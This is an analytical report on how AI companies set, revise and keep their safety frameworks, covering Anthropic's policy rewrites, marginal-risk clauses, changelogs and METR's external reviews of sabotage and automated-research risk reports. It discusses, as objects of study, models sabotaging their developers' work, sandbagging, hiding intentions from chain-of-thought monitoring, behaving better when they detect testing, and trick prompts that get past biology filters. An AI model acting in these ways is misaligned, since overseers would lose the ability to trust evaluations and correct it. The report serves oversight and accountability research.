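| xAI's full framework | Late disclosure | xAI's February draft | The calendar |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Threshold said not to apply | Limit of 50% on MASK | xAI's model card |
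| GPT-5.3-Codex | Disputed reading | Safeguards for models rated High in cybersecurity | OpenAI's system card |
| Deep Think | Disputed reading, and disputed facts | Evaluation after a material improvement | Published scores and the next model card |

In the two best-documented cases, the company under suspicion supplied the evidence. xAI published the 71.9% figure, and OpenAI volunteered that its monitoring fell short of the standard for a Safeguards Report. If OpenAI had described that monitoring more vaguely and flatteringly, the Midas Project would have had much less evidence. This gives companies a reason to write less candid system cards.

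Outsiders can sometimes produce their own evidence. MASK is a public test, so a researcher with access to a released Grok model could run it and check xAI's score. xAI's other numerical limit from 2025 required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, but outsiders can't repeat that test because xAI keeps the questions private. xAI reported that the filter on Grok 4.1 missed 3% of restricted biology requests, and 20% when the request included a trick to get past the filter. The framework didn't specify whether the limit applied to requests with or without such tricks. The model may also refuse requests that the filter misses, so these figures don't show whether xAI stayed within its limit.

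Companies also make mistakes that outsiders are unlikely to catch. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI found that its earlier cards had reported refusal rates for English prompts only, though it had meant to test several languages. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) includes a corrected MASK result, issued five days after the original. xAI deserves credit for disclosing both errors, but a watchdog comparing the original figures with the framework would have relied on wrong numbers.

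Promises about internal conduct are much harder to check. At "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in OpenAI's framework, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. A company that broke this promise would not have to publish anything that revealed the breach. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute concerned internal use, but outsiders learned the relevant facts only because OpenAI also released the model and wrote a system card for it.

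In July 2026 the same critics tried to apply the "Critical" threshold to a model that OpenAI was using internally. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026), Calvin and the founder of the Midas Project said the model's reported behaviour seemed to meet the framework's definition as they read it. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it planned to have safeguards that met the required standard before going further. Those are the right questions, but outsiders often can't do much more than ask them when a model is internal.

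Case reports also can't be used to estimate how often companies keep their promises, because watchdogs look for failures and have nothing to write about when a company runs every test on time. A small count is possible for xAI's MASK limit. Of the four later models in the table of scores, two stayed under the limit in every mode that xAI reported. Nobody has published a similar count across companies and promises, so six accusations could be a tenth of the commitments that came due or a tiny fraction of them.

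Counting accusations is also a poor way to compare companies. xAI was easy to catch because it had published a number, and a developer with no framework can't break one. A fairer comparison would check every release over a year against every clause of the company's framework and record the promises kept as well as those broken. For many clauses, outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had kept its promise.

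## How companies set and change their own thresholds

A company with a safety framework decides for itself where a capability threshold lies, whether a model has crossed it, and whether the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic sets its lower threshold for biological weapons at a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Its staff decide whether the test results show that much help and whether the model's filters are hard enough to get round.

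A company that doesn't want to hold back a model can raise the threshold, decide that the model falls below it, or accept weaker safeguards. Anyone can spot a change to the threshold or the required safeguards by comparing two versions of the framework, but outsiders may never learn that the company interpreted ambiguous test results generously.

Anthropic has published the fullest record of how a company sets and changes its thresholds. It released nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026 and keeps the old ones online.

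### Rules that Anthropic found hard to follow

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained some unusually precise rules. Anthropic had to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. It also had to leave a safety margin, equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective compute, between its current models and a dangerous one.

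When Anthropic replaced that version in October 2024, it reported four ways in which it had fallen short.

| Shortfall | Anthropic's explanation | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| It finished its latest tests three days late | The extra time let staff draw out more of the model's abilities | It extended the interval to six months |
| It replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy without updating the policy | The policy was ambiguous, and the new tests were better | It removed the ambiguity |
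| Some tests lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step | The risk of badly underestimating the model was low | It began tracking such gaps |
| It had not designed the tests in one domain around the sixfold margin | Nobody could yet predict such a margin with confidence | It adopted a more general requirement |

Anthropic judged that all four breaches posed minimal risk, which is plausible for the three-day delay. It deserves some credit for disclosing them, since outsiders would have struggled to discover most of them. But in three of the four cases, it changed the rule so that the same conduct would probably comply in future. The changes may have been sensible, since a deadline shouldn't make staff rush their tests, but they also meant that Anthropic had broken its rules and then decided for itself that the rules were at fault.

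Even a precise threshold can be hard to apply. The first version of Anthropic's RSP defined an autonomy threshold as success on more than half of a set of tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online critique of the October 2024 version, accused the company of treating this threshold as only a warning line. An Anthropic employee disagreed. Another reader reread the text and concluded that the threshold applied to a broad class of tasks, of which Anthropic had tested only five examples. The critic then withdrew the accusation and apologised.

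The same reader thought that five tasks made a poor test, and arithmetic supports this. A model that can do exactly half of all such tasks will fail at least three out of five about half the time. Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model managed it in one of ten attempts, which may have made the test more cautious.

The October 2024 version relied much less on fixed numbers. Anthropic dropped its predefined tests and required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It specified what safeguards had to achieve but left the choice of measures open. It also downgraded the autonomy threshold to a "checkpoint", which would prompt more tests and faster preparation but not automatically require stronger safeguards.

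A member of SaferAI called Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy weaker and vaguer than the old one. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* checks this claim part by part and agrees with much of it. It finds that the threshold for automating AI research had become much higher and the safeguards for released models were weaker, but that the security standard was about as demanding as before and had always been vague. It also objects that the decision process amounted to little more than the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer deciding.

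Yet the critic later accepted the move away from specific measures, because nobody knew which safeguards would matter most and a company committed to a detailed list might waste effort on the wrong ones. The critic added that strong general commitments need outside auditing, which the policy didn't provide. Without such auditing, the company decides both what a general standard requires and whether its own work meets it.

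### The security standard of May 2025

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's stricter set of safeguards for its more capable models. Its security part protects model weights against theft. From the start, it did not require protection against some very capable thieves, including highly skilled employees working for a foreign state. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic widened this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, so the standard no longer required the company to stop a skilled employee from stealing a model alone.

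Anthropic gave two reasons. It feared that many people might get help with biological weapons from a model without filters, and thought this more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft of the model. For models that could automate research, it mainly worried that the models themselves would sabotage the company's work, which they could do without being stolen.

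These are reasonable arguments, but Anthropic could equally have made them in October 2024, when it wrote the broader standard. The difference in May 2025 was that the standard was about to apply. Anthropic first used ASL-3 safeguards later that month. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of the policy, has acknowledged that staff disagreed about whether the standard covered sophisticated insiders. He thought stopping them would have been unrealistic in the time available.

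Anthropic might still have been right that this kind of theft added little risk. But it could have kept the broader standard and reported that its security didn't yet meet it. By amending the standard first, Anthropic avoided having to report a breach or delay a model.

### When tests stop giving clear answers

By early 2026 Anthropic was having trouble deciding whether its models had crossed some thresholds. In biology, Anthropic explains, its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time the trial ended.

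Anthropic was uncertain whether a model needed the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution. It could do this because the safeguards were affordable. The next levels required much more expensive protections, so taking the same precaution at those levels could have caused a long delay.

Anthropic's old policy also had a threshold for AI research, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic then had to make a public case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

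Two weeks later, Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which no longer contained that threshold. According to GovAI, Anthropic kept only a higher threshold for research, based on a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, and dropped the commitment to make the public case. Anthropic therefore no longer had to answer the question it had just described as hard.

The timing looks bad, but two facts count in the company's favour. Karnofsky had been pushing for a rewrite since February 2025, long before Opus 4.6. Anthropic also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, even though it had found the model was below the threshold. It had promised such reports for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5 because it didn't want to rely only on subjective judgements.

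### What replaced the old promises

Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause. It also separated what the company planned to do whatever its rivals did from what it thought the whole industry should do. The current version, 3.4, keeps this separation.

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 safeguards | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
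| Help with new chemical or biological weapons | Extend safeguards of at least that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on the threats | The same for well-funded groups, probably with security against theft by states |
| Misaligned models in important work | Describe the models, the monitoring and the risk in Risk Reports | A strong argument that models won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
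| Automation of research | Security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, better tests of models and safeguards | A strong argument that covers hostile states, the company's own leaders and models with dangerous goals |

The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it promises is widest for new kinds of weapons. It recommends protection against thieves with the resources of a state but promises only to extend roughly its existing level of protection. For several thresholds, it writes that it expects to meet its own recommendations, or to lead the industry, but can't guarantee that it will.

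GovAI describes Anthropic's new policy as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards and could lower them if its competitors did less. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if its competitors do enough or if Anthropic has a clear lead. The safeguards already in place stayed the same.

Anthropic replaced the old requirements with Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with dates. It calls these goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promises to grade its own progress. Anthropic thinks public goals can push staff to act, and it believes the old policy pushed them to work on filters against biological misuse.

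There is some early evidence that the goals work. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways round its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. It had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding by its deadline of January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists the goal as completed on 6 October, so by its own assessment the company met a specific and difficult goal early. Another goal, which it met by April, was less demanding because it only required Anthropic to launch some ambitious security projects.

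These successes don't show what Anthropic will do when a goal conflicts with a major release. Under the old policy, Anthropic was not supposed to go ahead with a model if safeguards were missing. Now, if it misses a Roadmap goal, it has to explain why in a Risk Report. It promises only to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal because it couldn't meet it.

### Pressure to find that a model is safe

Karnofsky defends the rewrite mainly on grounds of honesty. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause, perhaps for years, while it tried to build protections that might not be achievable. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company's judgments were unreasonable, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

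Karnofsky led the rewrite, so he had reason to find fault with the old policy, but few employees would want to admit publicly that their company was under pressure to understate risk. GovAI also treats the incentive as real. It is evident from the policy's design, because if a finding of danger triggers an expensive delay, the people who make the finding will feel the effects.

Events since then provide a rough test. If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic should have become more willing to declare a threshold crossed once doing so no longer implied a pause. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI research. It based this on what it expected from future models, although it could have waited for clearer evidence.

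That fits his account, but it isn't strong evidence for it. AI had advanced a great deal in nine months, and Anthropic had revised the definition of the threshold more than once, so it might have reached the same conclusion under the old policy. A critic could also say that Anthropic became candid only once candour had few consequences for it. Karnofsky would probably accept this and reply that an honest answer with few consequences is still useful, whereas companies won't give one if the consequences are serious.

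Another way to reduce the pressure is to have an outside body with no stake in the release decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The company could then keep the strict consequences. Anthropic argues that no established organisations do this kind of work, and it wants governments or other third parties to take on something like this role eventually. For now, Anthropic still makes the decision itself and has made the consequences less strict.

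### Whether a lone pause would make the world safer

Anthropic justifies the change mainly as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if it stopped to add safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. It concedes that this hadn't yet happened but says it was likely enough to prepare for.

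If Anthropic pauses while its rivals carry on, total risk rises only if the pause increases the rivals' combined risk by more than the risk Anthropic was creating. Suppose four companies each create a 1% risk of catastrophe, for a total of about 4%. Without Anthropic, the total falls to about 3% if the rivals' risk stays the same. If Anthropic's research and example had been lowering each rival's risk by 0.2 percentage points, the total after the pause would be 3.6%, so pausing would still help. If they had been lowering it by 0.4 points, the total would be 4.2%, and pausing would do harm. Nobody knows the real figures, and a company is likely to overestimate how much its presence reduces risk.

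Anthropic also argues that it couldn't meet the highest standards alone. It cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. This is a good reason not to promise such security by a fixed date, but a company would still have to decide what to do if it built a model that needed that much security. It could wait, as the old policy implied it would.

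Anthropic's conduct later in 2026 complicates the argument. In September its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly. In November, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment. Amodei called this delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

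So Anthropic could sustain a slowdown on its own for at least six weeks. That weakens any claim that competition rules out unilateral restraint, but it is little evidence that a company could pause for years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

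Anthropic had also made clear in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and the delay is consistent with that. A company can use this flexibility to be more careful than its rules require. But outsiders couldn't have demanded the delay, and they have no standard for judging whether six weeks was long enough.

### A mixed verdict and a harsher one

The two analysts who assessed version 3.0 for GovAI disliked it at first but came to view it more favorably. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep its promise and fall behind, leave the promise in place but use an exception to avoid it, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last, because using the exception would have rewarded the company for arguing that its models added little risk. They also valued the added openness of the Risk Reports.

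They still worried that, without the promise to pause, Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worried that the many people who had believed the promise was binding, and whom Anthropic had failed to correct, might trust its new commitments less. They feared that other companies might use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding any new reporting, and they were concerned that Anthropic would still set its own goals and judge its own progress.

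The analysts point out that besides those three options, Anthropic could have added modest unconditional promises, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it released models above a certain level. A company can keep such promises whatever its rivals do, so the collective action argument is not a reason to leave them out.

They were less alarmed than others that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, partly because they had never thought it was likely to pause. But if they were right, Anthropic had received credit for more than two years for a promise that informed readers didn't expect it to keep. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but points out that it had always been able to revise the policy.

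The analysts also argued that Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to campaign harder for regulation. The company has since moved in that direction. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law with risk assessments, audits, evaluators working inside companies and limits on the pace of development.

The fear that other companies would follow Anthropic in weakening their pledges to pause is hard to test. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened such pledges, according to the Future of Life Institute's panel, but Anthropic didn't start the trend, because xAI and Google DeepMind had already loosened parts of their frameworks in 2025.

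The harsher critics object to the practices as well as the wording. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) calls even the best practice Anthropic hopes to spread through the industry "woefully inadequate". He thinks the company is speeding up a dangerous race in exchange for improvements too small to make the race safe. He grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company, but says that at other times it doesn't.

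Much of the dispute is about how the rest of the world would react if one company paused alone. GovAI's analysts think such a pause could have been a credible warning that moved others to act. Karnofsky expects that, while the evidence of danger remains ambiguous, a pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its rivals. Both views are guesses, since no leading company has paused for long enough to test them.

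### Lowering safeguards because rivals have weaker ones

Several frameworks have let a company use a marginal risk argument to relax its safeguards, and Anthropic expanded its exception over time. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* compares the 2023 and 2024 wordings.

| Framework | When the clause applies | What follows | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe | Anthropic could loosen its restrictions substantially | Consult governments and make the case public as far as possible |
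| Anthropic, 2024 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and creates a serious risk | Anthropic might lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards | OpenAI could lower its own in that area | Confirm the facts, avoid a meaningful rise in overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
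| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic relies partly on a marginal risk argument when industry-wide risk is high | It may proceed | Compare itself with competitors, explain the benefits and report its efforts to win regulation |

The trigger in 2023 was close to a wartime emergency. A year later, an ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards could be enough.

Google DeepMind and Meta had looser provisions in their February 2025 frameworks, which both companies have since revised. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's most serious threshold applied to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so if another available model could do the same, Meta could argue that its own wasn't unique.

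OpenAI's clause is the most carefully limited of these, because it requires a public announcement and stronger protection than the rival's. It could still let safeguards decline gradually. Suppose three companies have safeguards of strength 80 and a fourth releases a similar model with safeguards of strength 40. If all three had OpenAI's clause, each could drop to 45 and truthfully say it was more protective than the fourth. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but each company would judge for itself how much risk its change added.

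A weakness of any marginal risk argument is that it can hold for each company even when the combined risk is large. Five companies can each say, correctly, that withdrawing their own model would make little difference because four others would remain. Anthropic's current rules partly address this problem. The company promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to what others have done. Readers could then see that the total risk was large even though the marginal risk was small.

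However, the extra duties depend on Anthropic's own findings. It must compare itself with its competitors only if it determines that the industry's risk is high and uses the comparison to justify going ahead. An executive who wanted to avoid needing approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust could say the comparison played only a minor role in the decision, though both bodies would still see the report and could object.

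The critic in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* thought that the 2024 exception was wrong to test whether the company's own contribution to risk was small. A responsible company trying to stay ahead of reckless ones might, on this view, be right to create substantial risk itself, as long as it lowers the total. The critic wanted the company to say openly how many deaths it expected to cause in a year and why holding back would be worse.

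Version 3.4 also contains promises that work in the opposite direction. In an appendix, Anthropic commits to delay development if it is close to having a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also commits to match its competitors if it has strong evidence that they can all show they have contained catastrophic risk. It will make a significant effort to copy any competitor's safeguard that is much better than its own and no more expensive, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

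Anthropic's promises to delay will rarely apply. One depends on all of its competitors, so a single secretive or careless company would release Anthropic from it, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. Another depends on Anthropic having a lead, and would have been little help in November 2026, when by Amodei's account the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. The promise to copy better safeguards is more practical, and outsiders could check whether Anthropic keeps it whenever a rival publishes a better method.

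### What a changelog records

Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy with a list of changes. Some of the listed changes reduce openness. In July 2026, Anthropic stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance see the unredacted Risk Reports, and instead required that at least 200 employees see them. The listed changes also include improvements, such as the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power, since April 2026, to demand an external review. The August 2026 Risk Report also has a section on changes to the policy.

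After publishing version 3.0 of its safety framework, Anthropic clarified two passages that readers had found unclear. One described a threshold that could have meant either doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the pace of AI progress, which are very different.

But a company writes its own changelog and decides how to describe each change. Anthropic called its May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders "a minor revision". Its changelog entry for version 3.0, the biggest change, consists of two sentences and a link to an explanation. In May 2026 its website offered marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for the two major rewrites, 2.0 and 3.0. A table matching each old commitment to its replacement would have been useful for those rewrites, even if a marked-up copy might not have been.

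A changelog also comes too late for anyone to object. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic promised to update the public text before any change took effect. It now promises to do so "prior to or on" the effective date, so a new rule can apply on the day outsiders first see it. The board must approve every change after consulting the Trust, which may slow the company down, but the public has no part in the process. A 60-day notice period, with an exception for emergencies, would give employees, legislators and journalists a chance to ask questions while the old promise still applied.

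A company's changelog may not show changes in how it applies its rules. When Anthropic decided in November 2026 that it had met its AI research threshold, it disclosed this in an amended filing for its stock market listing. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The wording of the threshold hadn't changed, so a reader who followed only the changelog would have missed one of the most important decisions made under the policy.

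The same is true of the slowdown that Anthropic announced that month. Lotz reports that, alongside the training delay and the pause in releases, the company adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei hopes to formalise such steps over time, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that a policy framework on the pace of development is due in January. But on 2 December Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as its current policy. That version doesn't mention the wait or the pause, so Anthropic could end either without amending the policy.

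## Reviews by outsiders with inside access

A company writes its own changelogs, system cards and Risk Reports, so readers see only the evidence the company chose. An external reviewer sees some of the rest and publishes an opinion on it. The best-documented examples are METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports since October 2025.

### The procedure on paper

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises only to "work toward a practice" of external review for most Risk Reports, and describes its approach as an experiment. Review is compulsory only if a report meets two conditions. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automating AI research. The public version must also be "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with the conclusions.

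Anthropic needs an outside reviewer for a Risk Report if its models have met the research threshold and the report is significantly redacted. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each find that a report is significantly redacted, but the threshold condition depends on the company's own finding about its models. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met the threshold. If it applies that finding to the models in its next Risk Report, it will need an outside reviewer unless it publishes the report nearly whole. Its earlier reviews were apparently voluntary. The Trust can also request a review of any Risk Report, though the result may stay private.

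Anthropic chooses the reviewer, but it has to consult its board and get the Trust's approval. The ban on financial interests in Anthropic covers the reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and everyone above them. The ban on close personal ties covers relatives, romantic partners and housemates, but not friends or former colleagues.

The reviewer receives the report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Anthropic must share it with the reviewer within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks the reviewer to publish comments within 30 days. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for feedback on a draft, but the formal review concerns a decision the company has already made. Anthropic hopes that the review will eventually be finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

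Anthropic must show every section of its report to at least one reviewer, and it may withhold passages only for legal reasons. This promise does not cover the data behind the report. Anthropic says only that it expects to "invest some time" in answering follow-up questions.

The reviewer comments on whether the report contains enough information and sound reasoning, where they disagree with it, and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. They also judge the redactions, including whether the public version leaves out anything relevant to those disagreements. Apart from confidential information, they may publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review.

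### The pilot review of October 2025

Anthropic tried out the process before its policy required any Risk Reports. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

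METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes in detail how the two organisations worked together. A small METR team received an unredacted draft on 20 August and spent about ten weeks on it, discussing it with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. The team also saw Anthropic's internal review, sample data from its misalignment tests, and the evidence it had used to rule out having reached an autonomy threshold.

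METR then asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that an outside evaluator has to make but can't easily test. Anthropic was asked to confirm that it hadn't secretly trained the model to do badly on dangerous tasks, or penalised it for writing suspicious things in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. METR also asked whether anyone had seen the model deliberately underperform, and whether Anthropic was holding back any other information that researchers would consider essential.

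Once a company has answered a checklist from outside reviewers, it can hide something the checklist covers only by making a specific false statement, which its own employees may recognise. Without a checklist, it can usually say that nobody asked. METR asked Anthropic to make its answers visible to its staff, and got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen them. METR managed to interview only one before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check, and the public can't check the answers because they remain confidential.

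Still, the checklist uncovered a mistake that readers of the published report had no way to discover. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may keep the intentions and stop writing them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR doesn't accuse Anthropic of misleading it, and probably nobody had looked closely enough.

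METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory reason about harmful goals "instinctually", without writing anything down or the tests making it obvious. It also thought Anthropic had understated the problem of evaluation awareness, where a model can tell when someone is testing it and may behave better as a result. METR considered both problems unlikely to matter much in a model with such limited abilities.

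An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and seventeen minor ones. The published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones. Some of these are new, so Anthropic dealt with more than half of the original complaints, but readers can't tell what most of them were. METR found the redactions reasonable. Anthropic followed METR's suggestion to tell readers that it had shared an estimate of how much it had scaled up effective compute for Opus 4, though METR couldn't verify the estimate directly.

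### An unsupported conclusion

In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a similar sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw five passages that the public version leaves out, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but found several of the supporting claims weak. Its main worry was again evaluation awareness. METR had also noticed some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment missed, which suggested that there might be more misbehaviour to find.

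The review published in May was harsher. It covers the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, in which the company argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to doing the work of Anthropic's researchers. The model had saturated most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

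METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises Anthropic's staff survey. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%, so even if everyone had chosen it, the survey could not have shown that the chance was very low. Staff could also see from the survey's title and introduction that it would help rule a threshold in or out, and a heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this framing might have biased staff towards answers that made the model look less capable.

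Five of the 16 employees initially gave some other answer. Anthropic asked them to clarify what they meant, but didn't ask those who had given the reassuring answer. Four of the five then put the chance below 50%. The fifth never answered the question directly, yet Anthropic wrote that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, though METR received only summaries of the conversations.

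METR also objected to the argument that the survey was meant to support. Anthropic reasoned that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate research. METR replied that AI could greatly speed up research long before that, for example by running and analysing all the experiments while people chose the direction.

METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because its own tests and the lack of any public reports of Opus 4.6 automating a field suggested that the model couldn't do so. Without this evidence from outside the report, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic.

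METR published two versions of its May review. The original covers the Risk Report as of 27 April, and the updated one assumes corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make in response. The verdict is the same in both, but the updated version omits one minor issue and one significant one, the miscounted survey answer. In the updated summary, METR has no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence. METR recommends reading the original. Publishing both was a good decision, because if reviewers published only the updated version, a company could correct its mistakes before the review came out and readers would never learn of them.

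In both its March and May reviews, METR relied partly on the fact that people had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks or months without a disaster. That kind of evidence doesn't exist on the day a model is released, and outsiders never have it for a model that stays internal. If Anthropic had offered the same survey as its main evidence about a powerful unreleased model, METR would have had far less reason to agree.

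### Who controls the text

The October 2026 review of the misalignment section was much lighter, because Jurkovic and colleagues had only the internal version of the August Risk Report. Anthropic used neither its veto nor its right to redact. METR made small changes to wording and method in response to Anthropic's comments, but did not change its conclusions. A reviewer with only the report can find gaps in its reasoning, but would probably have missed the mistake about training pressure in 2025, which was found because METR could ask for more information.

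A company has even more control when it can edit what an evaluator writes. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, mainly using information from Anthropic. METR drafted a summary for the system card, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. METR disclosed this arrangement, so readers can at least weigh the wording accordingly.

| Published | What METR had to work with | Anthropic's control over the text |
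|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Unredacted drafts, internal documents, written answers, interviews | Check for confidential information; no changes |
| May 2026, automated research | A private supplement on the survey and monitoring, written answers | Right to redact or veto; used neither |
| September 2026, Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, ten working days of testing | Could edit the summary, subject to METR's approval |
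| October 2026, misalignment | The internal Risk Report | Right to redact or veto; used neither |
| November 2026, research acceleration | Extensive non-public data | Right to redact; removed most of the key evidence |

A veto can influence a review even if the company never uses it, because the reviewers know about it while they write. This risk was smaller in the spring of 2026 because Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. METR still wanted companies to have no control beyond redaction. The vetoes were also more restrictive than Anthropic's own written procedure, which requires only confidentiality from reviewers, although Anthropic apparently didn't have to follow that procedure for these reviews.

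A company that gives up its veto over a reviewer's conclusions can still withhold the evidence for them. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. As a result, readers often can't check METR's reasons for its conclusions.

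### Reviews at other companies

The idea for the checklist came from METR's work with OpenAI. Before the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI answered a similar list of questions, and METR used the answers alongside its own tests. METR published a summary of that checklist, whereas Anthropic's answers are still private. However, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5 before publication.

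For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might be misaligned. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. People outside a company usually know least about these models. A single reviewer working with all four companies can also notice when one does something the others don't. METR states that, apart from exceptions it marks in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

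These reviews are voluntary. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in pilot risk assessments. The list does not include xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral, the three companies that got an F from the Future of Life Institute in July 2026. So the reviews have mostly covered companies that already disclose more than their rivals.

### Evaluators with desks in the building

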